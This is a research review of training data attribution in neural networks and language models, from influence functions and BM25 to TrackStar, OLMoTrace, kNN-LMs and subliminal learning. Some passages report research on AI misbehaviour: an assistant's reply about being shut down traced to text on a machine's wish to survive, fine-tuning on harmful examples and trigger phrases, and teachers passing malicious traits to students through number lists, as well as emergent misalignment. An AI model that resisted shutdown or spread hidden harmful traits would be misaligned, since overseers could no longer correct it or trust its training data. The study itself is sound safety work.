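In Koh and Liang's tests of logistic regression on handwritten digits, the predicted changes in loss closely matched those from actually deleting training examples and retraining. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86. The network's training had not fully converged and its Hessian was not invertible in the way the theory requires, so they added a constant to the Hessian's diagonal, a technique called damping.

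Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested influence functions on larger networks. For each of two test images, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence, removed each in turn and continued training from the existing parameters. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and actual rankings by influence for networks trained with weight decay.

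| Network | Digits, hardest test image | Digits, median test image | CIFAR-10, hardest | CIFAR-10, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each figure comes from one test image and 40 deletions, so small differences mean little, but the decline from the smallest network to the largest is clear. On ImageNet, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues point out that the retraining itself was unreliable there. Training for longer on all the data changed the loss on one of the test images by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million.

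They also reported that, on a dataset of 150 flowers, influence estimates became less accurate as tiny networks were made deeper or wider. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated this experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of depth or width. The original paper had reported no statistical tests. Epifano and colleagues' results cast doubt on depth and width as the explanation in small networks, but they also saw accuracy fall sharply in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, which supports the original warning about relying on these estimates in practice.

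Epifano and colleagues mainly criticise how influence functions are checked. A ranking correlation ignores the size of the effects, and they show two cases that both score about 0.85, although in one the estimated and actual changes differ greatly. They also tracked the test loss as training resumed after a deletion. It settled smoothly for the flowers but fluctuated for the digits, a sign that the parameters had left the minimum around which the formula is valid. They conclude that there is no good evidence that influence functions are inaccurate. That conclusion is too generous if influence functions are meant to support the causal claim, because nobody can validate them.

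### What the estimate approximates

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch between influence functions and retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random parameters, while the formula starts from the trained ones.
- Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
- Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so retraining also includes the effect of further training.
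- The formula treats a curved relationship as a straight line.
- Software can only approximate the inverse Hessian.

Only the last two are calculation errors. The first three contributed the most in every kind of network tested, from small classifiers to a two-layer language model.

Bae and colleagues then defined the proximal Bregman response function, which leaves out the first three parts. It is the result of adjusting the trained network so that its loss on one example rises slightly, while its outputs on the training data stay as close as possible to what they were and its parameters stay close to their original values. The table compares how well influence estimates ranked the effects of 20 random deletions on the loss for a test digit, under three definitions of "effect".

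| Network | Retraining from random parameters | Retraining from trained parameters | Adjusting the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Every value in the first column is close to zero. This test was harder than Basu and colleagues' because it used random examples, most of which have tiny effects that are easily lost in noise. The last column shows that the formula does approximate a well-defined quantity.

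Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something different from what people usually want to know. The functions estimate the effect of adjusting a finished network to do slightly worse on a training example, which is useful for finding mislabelled data. But this doesn't show what the network would have learned without that example, which is what the causal claim is about. The results for the same example could also differ between two networks trained from different random starts.

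### The same outliers for every input

Training examples on which the network makes large errors are influential for many inputs. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (*RelatIF*, 2020) found the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Only 2,279 different training images appeared, and the network gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.43. Nearest neighbours also repeat, because some training examples, called hubs, are close to many inputs. But hubs lie near the centre of the data, while the images found in this study are mostly outliers.

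Barshan and colleagues' remedy, relative influence, divides each example's influence by the size of the parameter change that deleting it would cause:

relative influence of z = g(t) · H⁻¹g(z) / |H⁻¹g(z)|

For a given test input, this method ranks training examples by the cosine of the angle between g(t) and H⁻¹g(z). An outlier that changes the parameters a lot now ranks high only if it changes them in a direction that matters for this input. The number of different training images rose to 8,264, and the average probability of their correct labels rose to 0.92.

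Ordinary and relative influence picked different training examples for a network that guessed the language of a surname. For "Vasyukov", which the network correctly classified as Russian, ordinary influence picked Russian names that the network mistook for Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Nasikan". Relative influence picked "Gasyukov", "Tsayukov" and other names ending in "-kov". The names ending in "-kov" are more convincing, but the misclassified names may be more useful to someone trying to improve the network.

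Barshan and colleagues also tested the selections by retraining a logistic regression model on handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, they deleted the training image that each method ranked highest, then measured the rise in loss on the test image and the overall change in loss across the training set.

| Method | Rise in test loss | Change across the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.0106 | 0.879 |
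| Relative influence | 0.0084 | 0.080 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.044 |

Nearest neighbours had about half the effect of the most influential images, though the standard errors of around 0.0025 leave this ratio uncertain. The ratio of a training image's effect on the test image to its effect on the rest of the data was 0.11 for both the nearest neighbour and the image chosen by relative influence, but only 0.01 for the most influential image. Resemblance was therefore a fair guide to effects specific to the test image in this simple model, but it may be a worse guide in networks. The two methods shared 26% to 35% of their top choices for the digits, but only 3% to 6% for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

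### Why the cosine of gradients looks so good

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* recommended the cosine of gradients based on the scores below. They show how often a measure's top training example passed the same-class and same-subclass tests, averaged over several datasets and models. The same-class test uses the network's predicted class. For the same-subclass test, the researchers merged the original classes into two.

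| Measure | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Relative influence | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.996 | 0.75 |
| Cosine of last-layer representations | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Cosine of representations at all layers | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Influence functions scored badly because a few training examples had extremely long gradients and ranked first for inputs of every class. Using the cosine solves that problem because it doesn't depend on gradient length, but it also removes the formula's distinction between well-learned and poorly learned neighbours. If two equally close examples have the same label, and the model assigns that label a probability of 0.6 for one and 0.999 for the other, their last-layer gradients differ in length by a factor of 400 but give the same cosine.

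Comparing last-layer gradients by cosine is close to ordinary neighbour search. By the last-layer formula, the cosine of two gradients is the cosine of the errors multiplied by the cosine of the representations. With two classes and a single score, the cosine of the errors is +1 if the labels match and −1 if they don't. If the representations contain no negative numbers, as is common, the example with the highest gradient cosine is the nearest neighbour, by cosine distance, among the training examples with the predicted label, so it automatically passes the same-class test.

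With more classes, or with gradients from every layer, the result is no longer guaranteed, but the errors of two examples with the same label still never point in opposing directions. The class score is therefore near-perfect mostly because the similarity includes the label. The subclass score is more informative, because matching errors alone did no better than chance on that test. But even on that test, the cosine of representations at all layers did almost as well.

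The paper's third test compared the rankings from a trained network with those from a randomly initialized one, since rankings that stay the same can't depend on what the network learned. All the gradient measures passed, as did cosine similarity between last-layer representations, but cosine similarity between representations at all layers failed because its rankings hardly changed on some datasets.

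### Language models

Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation to the Hessian to make these sizes manageable. They checked the approximation against Bae and colleagues' adjusted network, so their results are also about the trained model, not about retraining.

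The influential text became more abstract as the models grew. One query was an AI assistant's reply about being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential passages mostly shared strings of words with the reply, while for the largest model they shared its themes, such as a machine's wish to survive. Because the patterns changed so much with size, Grosse and colleagues were unsure how far they applied to the still larger model that had written the replies.

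Influence also depended heavily on word order. For a sentence that names George Washington after the phrase "first president of the United States", training passages with the same order had a strong influence, while passages that put the name before the description had almost none. A search that counts shared words would score both orders the same. The result makes sense for a model that learns to predict each word from the words before it, since predicting a name from a description trains a different skill from predicting the description from the name.

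Nearest neighbours and influential examples often differ in newer models too. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared the rankings from 12 methods across seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Gradient-based methods agreed moderately with each other. Their agreement with methods based on representations or shared words was low, and it varied by task but was consistent across models. Similar text therefore can't be assumed to be influential, though the low agreement doesn't show which method is right.

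Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the estimates on language models. They trained one model with sentences containing a certain grammatical feature, such as a reflexive pronoun, and another with every such sentence removed. They then took test sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" that only the first model scored higher than an ungrammatical version, and checked whether influence functions picked out the sentences removed from the second model's training data. On average the influential sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the feature. Some of the mismatch may be legitimate, because a model can learn grammar from indirect evidence, though the test was designed to limit this.

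The formula's predictions did worse when tested directly. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters learned to decline unanswerable questions during fine-tuning. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, then deleted them or doubled their weight and retrained with the data in the same order. The effects were weak and unstable, and sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

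Rewriting the responses in the same examples worked much better. The models declined more often when Luo and colleagues replaced the responses with refusals, and less often when they replaced them with attempts to answer. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples, so influence functions had helped identify useful examples to rewrite. But rewriting an example changes what the model learns from it, so these results don't show that the original examples had caused the behaviour.

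### Following the whole training run

Newer estimators drop the assumption that training ended at a minimum. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats the entire training run as one calculation, from the initial parameters and the weight of each example to the final output. It applies the chain rule backwards through every training step to find the exact rate at which the output would change with each example's weight. An example that shaped the network early in training can therefore still receive credit, even if the trained network has almost no error on it.

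Ilyas and Engstrom describe the resulting predictions as near-optimal, as measured by the linear datamodeling score. They kept the random choices in training fixed, so the retrained networks differed only because of the missing data. This removes the noise that made earlier comparisons hard to interpret, but the predictions then apply only to one particular training run.

The method takes a lot of computation because each output needs its own pass back through training, so Sindlinger and colleagues left it out of their tests. The method still relies on a rate of change. If a network has memorized a lone example, reducing that example's weight slightly may have little effect at any point in training, although deleting it would change the answer.

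## Tracing language model outputs to similar or influential text

Methods such as MAGIC are too computationally demanding for tracing many answers from a large language model back to training text, so people usually score the training passages with methods that need less computation.

BM25, a standard search formula, ranks passages by the words they share with the prompt and answer:

score = Σ idf(w) · n(w)(k + 1) / (n(w) + kℓ)

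The sum covers the shared words. Here n(w) is the number of times word w occurs in the passage, k is a constant such as 1.2, and ℓ is 1 for a passage of average length and greater for longer ones. The weight idf(w) is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of the total number of passages to the number that contain w. In a collection of a million passages, a name that occurs in 100 of them has a weight of about 9.2, and a word that occurs in 50,000 has a weight of about 3. In a passage of average length, ten occurrences of a word count only about twice as much as one.

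Embedding search uses a separate network trained to give similar vectors to texts with related meanings, so it can find a paraphrase that shares few words with the answer. Hidden-state similarity compares the language model's own representations, usually those of the last token at the last layer. Gradient methods include influence functions and simpler related techniques.

BM25 and embedding search don't use the language model, so they return the same passages for any model that gives the same answer, even one that never saw those passages in training. They can identify the causes of an answer only to the extent that text resembling the answer tends to be the text that led the model to produce it.

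### Word-for-word matches

The most literal kind of search looks for exact copies. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data is public. For the largest of these models, the data comes to 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works as follows:

1. Find each stretch of the response that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match.
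2. Keep the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. To measure this, multiply together how common each token is, so that long stretches with rare words get the lowest values.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Rank the documents by BM25, with the prompt and response as the query.

A sorted index of the training data makes this fast enough to take about 4.5 seconds per response.

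A match proves that the wording occurs in the training data, and the user can open the source and judge whether it is reliable. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document affected the output, and that it isn't a citation. But they also justify the approach with the heuristic that documents that overlap with the output are likely to have influenced it. It is safer to follow the warning, because they did not test for influence and a model could have learned the same phrase from many other documents.

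The lack of a match is only weak evidence that an output has no source in the training data. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often failed to find the true source of a piece of code when someone had renamed its variables. Each new name interrupts the matching text, leaving short fragments that many documents share.

Matches can also fall in the less important parts of a response. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to an OLMo model's moral judgements and found 86% of the copied tokens in the intermediate reasoning and about 1% in the decision. Decisions are usually much shorter than the reasoning before them, so this doesn't prove that the model copied a smaller share of their text.

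### Text that states a fact and text that teaches it

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared similarity with influence on a much larger scale than earlier work in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 160-billion-token collection of web text. They then searched all 365 million passages in C4 for the text behind 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located.

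Their gradient method, TrackStar, has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for the answer and for every training passage.
2. Divide each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, so that a few parameters don't dominate.
3. Compress each gradient to 65,536 numbers by a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products.
4. Reduce the directions that many gradients share, including those that come from the wording of the prompts. This takes the place of the inverse Hessian.
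5. Scale each result to length 1 and take the dot product of the answer's with each passage's.

The last step, like Barshan and colleagues' relative influence, keeps passages with very large gradients from ranking high for every question.

Chang and colleagues measured separately whether the retrieved passages stated the fact and whether they affected the model. For the first, they used the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank of the first passage that states the fact, averaged over all facts. Ranks of 1, 2 and 10 would give 0.53. For the second, they trained the finished model for one step on a single retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They averaged the change over the top ten passages for each fact.

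They ran both tests on C4 and on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences with labels showing which facts they state.

| Text chosen by | Mean reciprocal rank, C4 | Rise in probability, C4 | Mean reciprocal rank, Wikipedia | Rise in probability, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83% | 0.592 | 0.41% |
| Gecko (embedding search) | 0.636 | 0.54% | 0.620 | 0.31% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11% | 0.365 | 0.90% |
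| Labels (sentences that state the fact) | – | – | – | 0.52% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer about two and a half times as much as training on BM25's. On Wikipedia, even the sentences labelled as stating the fact had a smaller effect than the passages TrackStar found. BM25 is therefore better for checking an answer, but the passages it finds may not be the ones that most affect the model.

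The one-step test is a substitute for retraining, which would take too much compute for a model of this size. It measures the effect of adding a passage at the end of training, but the causal claim is about what would happen if the passage had been left out from the start. Like influence functions, the test can therefore give a low score to a passage that the model needed but has already learned well. The Wikipedia sentences were not drawn from the model's training data, so that version of the test shows which text would teach the model a fact but can't identify the text it learned the fact from.

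The test also favours gradient methods, because the effect of one small training step is roughly a dot product of gradients. But this can't fully explain TrackStar's success. On C4, a version that skipped the scaling to length 1 in steps 4 and 5 chose passages that raised the probability by only 0.04%, mostly because they were long and irrelevant.

The top passages TrackStar retrieved were often related to the fact without stating it. For facts that appeared in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, close to 40% of the top passages stated the fact and another 40% at least partly matched one of the names in it. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have inferred the city from the name. Other passages look like noise, such as a podcast announcement retrieved for the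 fact that Cadillac began in Detroit.

The gap between the two kinds of text narrowed as models improved. TrackStar's mean reciprocal rank rose with the amount of training and with model size, from 154 million parameters to 8 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely more on text that states the facts. The gap remained at 8 billion parameters, though it may be smaller in today's much larger models.

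### Taking the facts out of Wikipedia

Sindlinger and colleagues retrained models without the relevant text, for facts as well as grammar. They trained one small model on English Wikipedia and another on a version without the sentences that named both parts of a tested fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. If either name had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed the sentences that contained that name without the other.

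The full model was correct on about 660 (20.5%) of the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia covered well enough. The filtered model was wrong on 261 of those 660 but still correct on about 400. It was also correct on some facts that the full model got wrong, so its overall accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points.

The surviving facts suggest that a model can often answer correctly without training on sentences that state the fact. But some of those sentences probably remained in the training data, because the filter could not recognize every way of referring to a person or place. The questions were also multiple choice, so the model could sometimes have guessed based on which kinds of answer are common. Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so random variation may account for some of the 261 losses.

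They then used influence functions to look for the text behind the facts that only the full model knew. Of the ten most influential sentences, 19% named both parts of the fact and 66% named just one. Some of the sentences that named one part may still have helped the model learn the fact, since such sentences are far more common and the filter had removed many of them too.

Less defensibly, 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling gradients to equal length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. Chang and colleagues had found the same scaling essential for keeping out long, irrelevant passages.

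### Invented facts

It is hard to know which documents an attribution method should find when the facts are real. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, solved this by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter language model on invented facts. In one task, the model learned that a function with an invented name always returns a certain value. In the other, it learned rules that assigned objects to queues based on a single property, such as "stalled". The test questions used wording that never occurred in the training documents.

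The model could have learned a fact only from the documents about it. Yu and colleagues measured what share of these documents a method ranked in its top N, where N is the number of documents about the fact.

Gradient methods did badly when many documents taught the same fact. On the function task, TRAK, a gradient method that also uses random projections, found about 90% of the right documents when there was one per fact but less than 10% when there were 50. EK-FAC's share, using the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used for influence functions, fell from 70% to 45%. Yu and colleagues also added distractors, documents that copied the format of the test questions but described irrelevant functions. TRAK then found almost none of the right documents. On the queue task, no gradient method found more than 32%.

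Some loss of accuracy is reasonable when 50 documents teach the same fact, because a method that estimates the effect of deleting a single document should give redundant documents low scores. But they should still rank above documents about other functions. Yu and colleagues found that much of the problem came from how the methods added up the evidence within a document.

Part of the cause is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token. Compare its gradient with that of another loss, the negative log-odds:

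gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p / (1 − p))

The factor 1 − p is the error term that gave well-learned neighbours little weight in the last-layer formula. Here it can shrink the contribution of the token that states the fact, because the model has learned it. The document's many other tokens then outweigh what is left of that contribution.

Yu and colleagues removed the factor by using log-odds, and scored each document by only its ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test of simple gradient dot products, with distractors and 50 documents per fact, the share of correct documents was 1% with neither change, 30% with only the top tokens, 35% with only log-odds and 100% with both. Averaged over all the tests, the two changes together raised the share by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

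These gains show that the methods got better at finding documents that state a fact, but those may not be the documents that most affect the answer. Yu and colleagues got better evidence of influence on an existing benchmark of real facts by deleting the highest-ranked documents and retraining the model. With the largest number of deletions, accuracy fell by 40% when they used TRAK with log-odds, compared with 8% for ordinary TRAK. For EK-FAC, both changes together increased the fall from 30% to 46%. The documents ranked highest by the improved scores therefore had more effect, as a group, on the model's accuracy.

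BM25 did well in all the tests with invented facts. Each function had a unique name and each rule had its own words, so a word search would almost always find the right text. Hidden-state similarity performed poorly in every setting.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

Hidden-state similarity did much better in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20 harmful examples and about 230 harmless ones, then gave the models new harmful requests. For each response, they checked whether the top-ranked training example was harmful.

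| Task | Model | Hidden-state similarity | Best influence method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | Llama 2 | 97.7% | 7.3% |
| Harmful examples | Mistral | 96.0% | 21.2% |
| Same emotion | Llama 2 | 88.5% | 33.2% |
| Same emotion | Mistral | 92.2% | 43.8% |
| Same trigger phrase, out of five | Llama 2 | 100% | 42.6% |
| Same trigger phrase, out of five | Mistral | 95.7% | 20.0% |

The harmful examples caused the behaviour as a group. Llama 2 fulfilled 0.48% of the harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone and about 90% after fine-tuning on the mixture. But the test doesn't show that the top-ranked harmful example mattered more than the other 19. It measures whether a method can recognize the right kind of example, which similarity measures are naturally good at.

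Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on the examples each method selected. Models trained on the examples chosen by hidden-state similarity were more accurate on two of three tasks, and all the methods did about equally well on the third. Those examples were evidently good for teaching the tasks, but this test doesn't show which examples produced a particular answer.

They attribute the failure of influence functions partly to measuring changes in parameters instead of changes in behaviour. As evidence, they note that fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful and harmless data moved its parameters equally far but had very different effects on its behaviour. But influence functions also account for the direction of the parameter change, by multiplying it by the gradient of the test loss. A more likely weakness is that the formulas they describe do not scale gradients to equal length. In Chang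 and colleagues' Wikipedia test, scaling alone raised the mean reciprocal rank of simple gradient similarity from 0.064 to 0.266.

Yu and colleagues' results are compatible with Li and colleagues' if hidden states represent the kind of request better than its details. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in many ways, but questions about two invented functions may differ only in the name and the value, so a model's last hidden state could be almost the same for both.

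Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) also found in *DATE-LM* that small changes to a benchmark can greatly affect results. Attribution methods became much worse at finding unsafe training examples when the harmless data included refusals of similar requests. For the test on facts, Jiao and colleagues rewrote some of the text so that shared words no longer revealed the answer. No method was best at every task, and BM25, which beats gradient methods on some other benchmarks, did worse than them on this one.

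The number of candidates matters too. Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when it searched for the right sentences among 300 distractors per fact, as in earlier studies, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences.

Schoenegger and Roth avoided having to choose a benchmark by comparing their 12 methods' rankings directly. Agreement between different types of method was low, and it was close to zero between gradients and embeddings. They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random training examples another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same type. Between types, it exceeded 65% only for word overlap and embeddings.

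Their comparison of individual examples suggests some reasons. BM25 often matched instructions that many prompts shared, such as a template for having the model adopt a persona. Gradient, hidden-state and embedding methods sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, which are on a different topic but respond to the user in a similar way.

Embedding search may discard the training examples that a gradient method would have ranked highest, so it is not a safe way to narrow down the candidates before the more compute-intensive gradient method scores them.

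### Procedures behind worked answers

The text that influences a multi-step answer may show a method without containing the answer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used influence functions to rank 5 million training documents for two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The rankings covered 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or a simple equation.

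The answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even counting answers whose steps appeared in separate documents.

The influential documents for mathematical questions often showed the right procedure with different numbers. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or mathematics for calculating a slope. A document that was influential for one slope question tended to be influential for the others. Factual questions mostly lacked this pattern, as did control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning.

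Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models drew on general procedures instead of retrieving answers. But they ranked only 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the training data, so the documents with the answers might have been missing. This is less of a concern for arithmetic, because the sample contained steps of the answers to 13 of the 20 questions, in documents that were not among the 500 most influential. For slopes and equations, they found only three such steps, so the low rate of answers among the top documents is weaker evidence against retrieval.

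These results come from influence estimates, and Ruis and colleagues did not retrain the models without the procedural documents. They did check the estimates on a smaller scale by deleting fine-tuning examples and retraining a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy fell more when they used influence functions to choose which examples to delete than when they used gradient similarity.

Searching for the words and numbers in a question would probably miss many of these documents. For example, a page of JavaScript that calculates slopes may share almost nothing with a question about two particular points except the operation needed to answer it.

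### Language models that look up their neighbours

Some language models do compare the current text with stored cases. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, added a memory to an ordinary language model without any further training. For every position in a text collection, the memory stores the model's representation of the preceding words together with the word that came next. To predict a new word, the system finds the stored representations nearest to the current one and combines their next words with the model's own prediction:

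neighbours' probability of word y = share of Σ exp(−dᵢ) that comes from neighbours followed by y

final probability = λ × neighbours' probability + (1 − λ) × model's probability

Here dᵢ is the squared distance to neighbour i. The first line is essentially the generalized context model, with words as its categories. If neighbours at squared distances of 1 and 3 were followed by "Dutch" and one at 2 by "German", the neighbours would give "Dutch" a probability of 0.76. If the model alone gives it 0.2 and λ is 0.25, the final probability is 0.34.

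The process claim is true of the part of this prediction that comes from the neighbours. The rest comes from the ordinary network. The system used 1,024 neighbours for each word, so showing only the nearest few would leave most of them out.

The memory improved predictions even when it contained only text the model had already learned from. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, fell from 18.65 to 16.12 on Wikipedia articles. The improvement was greatest for rare patterns such as names and facts. As with ResMem, the improvement suggests that the network alone was not making full use of such comparisons, which is some evidence against the looser version of the process claim.

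*Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) found that better word prediction did not lead to better reasoning. The study added memories of general text or mathematics textbooks to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models predicted text better, as measured by perplexity, when the memory suited the text, and they improved slightly on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. On most reasoning tasks, the models did slightly worse. With the general memory, for instance, Llama 2's score on school mathematics problems fell from 14.8% to 12.1%.

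The system's errors came only partly from failing to find the right neighbour. Even when Geng and colleagues made sure that the correct answer was always among the neighbours, accuracy on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles rose only from 25% to 50%. One question asked for an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and made a guest appearance in *Twin Peaks*. The nearest neighbours supplied actors from *Stargate SG-1*, whose names fit the surrounding words but who met only one of the two conditions.

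## Learned behaviour whose source data looks unrelated

The searches described so far assume that the training text behind an answer resembles it in wording, subject or the procedure it shows. This assumption fails for two kinds of learned behaviour. In subliminal learning, a language model picks up a preference from data such as lists of numbers. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to questions about other subjects.

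### A preference learned from numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. They started with two copies of a language model and gave one of them, the teacher, a preference such as a love of owls. The teacher generated lists of numbers, and the researchers discarded anything that referred to the preference. They then fine-tuned the other copy, the student, on the remaining lists. The student chose owls more often when asked for its favourite animal.

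In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) repeated the experiment with two small models and 30,000 lists per animal. One list from an owl-loving teacher continues 817, 53, 29, 751, 372 with 43, 19, 582, 291, 857. After training on such lists, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters named the teacher's animal in almost every answer. The effect was smaller in the other model and varied a lot between animals.

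Harmful behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a teacher with malicious instructions wrote the number lists, and 29.55% of the student's responses were then malicious.

### Why unrelated outputs can teach a trait

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for why this happens when teacher and student start with the same parameters. A simplified version covers one small training step for each model. Let g_a be the gradient of the output that expresses the trait, such as the score for "owl", and g_u the gradient of an output for an unrelated input.

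1. The teacher learns the trait by moving its parameters by εg_a, where ε is a small step size.
2. This also changes the teacher's output for the unrelated input, by about ε(g_a · g_u).
3. The student still has the original parameters. Training it to match the teacher's new output moves them by ηε(g_a · g_u)g_u, where η is the student's step size.
4. The student's trait output therefore changes by about ηε(g_a · g_u)².

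A square is never negative, so the student's first step can't weaken the trait, and it strengthens the trait unless the two gradients are exactly at right angles. Suppose g_a is (1, 1) and g_u is (3, −1). Their dot product is 2, so the trait output rises by 4ηε. If g_u is (−3, 1), the dot product is −2 and the trait output still rises by 4ηε.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) expresses this argument in terms of the tangent kernel, the measure of gradient similarity in Domingos's formula. The kernel appears as a factor twice, first when learning the trait changes the teacher's unrelated output, and again when matching that output changes the student's trait. If the models have different starting parameters, the two factors come from different networks and may have opposite signs. For instance, if the student's g_u were (1, −3), the factors would be 2 and −2, and the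 trait would weaken.

In a version of the experiment with images, the teacher learned to classify handwritten digits and had some extra outputs that its training ignored. A student with the same starting parameters was trained to reproduce those extra outputs, using only images of random noise. It then classified digits well above chance, though it had never seen a digit or a label. The nearest training examples to any digit would be patches of noise, with no class labels to compare with the student's answer, so even the agreement claim would be impossible to test.

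The argument applies only to the student's first training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) point out that later steps may not stay aligned with the teacher's, because the student's gradients change as it learns.

### Models with different starting parameters

Early experiments suggested that subliminal learning required the teacher and student to start from the same parameters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that it can also occur when they don't, though usually much more weakly. They compared students of biased teachers with control students, which had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students gave their teacher's favoured animal a higher probability than any control did, and how much those students'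 probabilities had risen relative to their matched controls.

| Models | What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia | Starting parameters, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia | Data order, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
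| OLMo | Everything | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo | Starting parameters, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo | Training text, but not starting parameters | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 points |

The medians leave out students that did not beat every control, so they overstate the typical effect. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models also tended to follow long training that made the students worse at predicting text. But in every row the effect occurred too often to be chance, and it even occurred between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures.

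### What the number lists contain

A teacher that loves cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. If associations like this passed the preference to the student, a good enough search might find them. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should disrupt learned associations and so weaken the effect, but the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in their Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in Llama.

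They conclude that the link between animal and numbers is largely an accident of the particular network. If so, lists from a tiger-loving teacher need not resemble those from a lion-loving one. But they tried only one form of noise, and they accept that accidental links may not drive the effect in an unaltered model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often acquire related traits as well as the teacher's own, which seems to support a role for meaning. Both explanations could be right, since the numbers could have an accidental link to a trait that is linked to similar ones.

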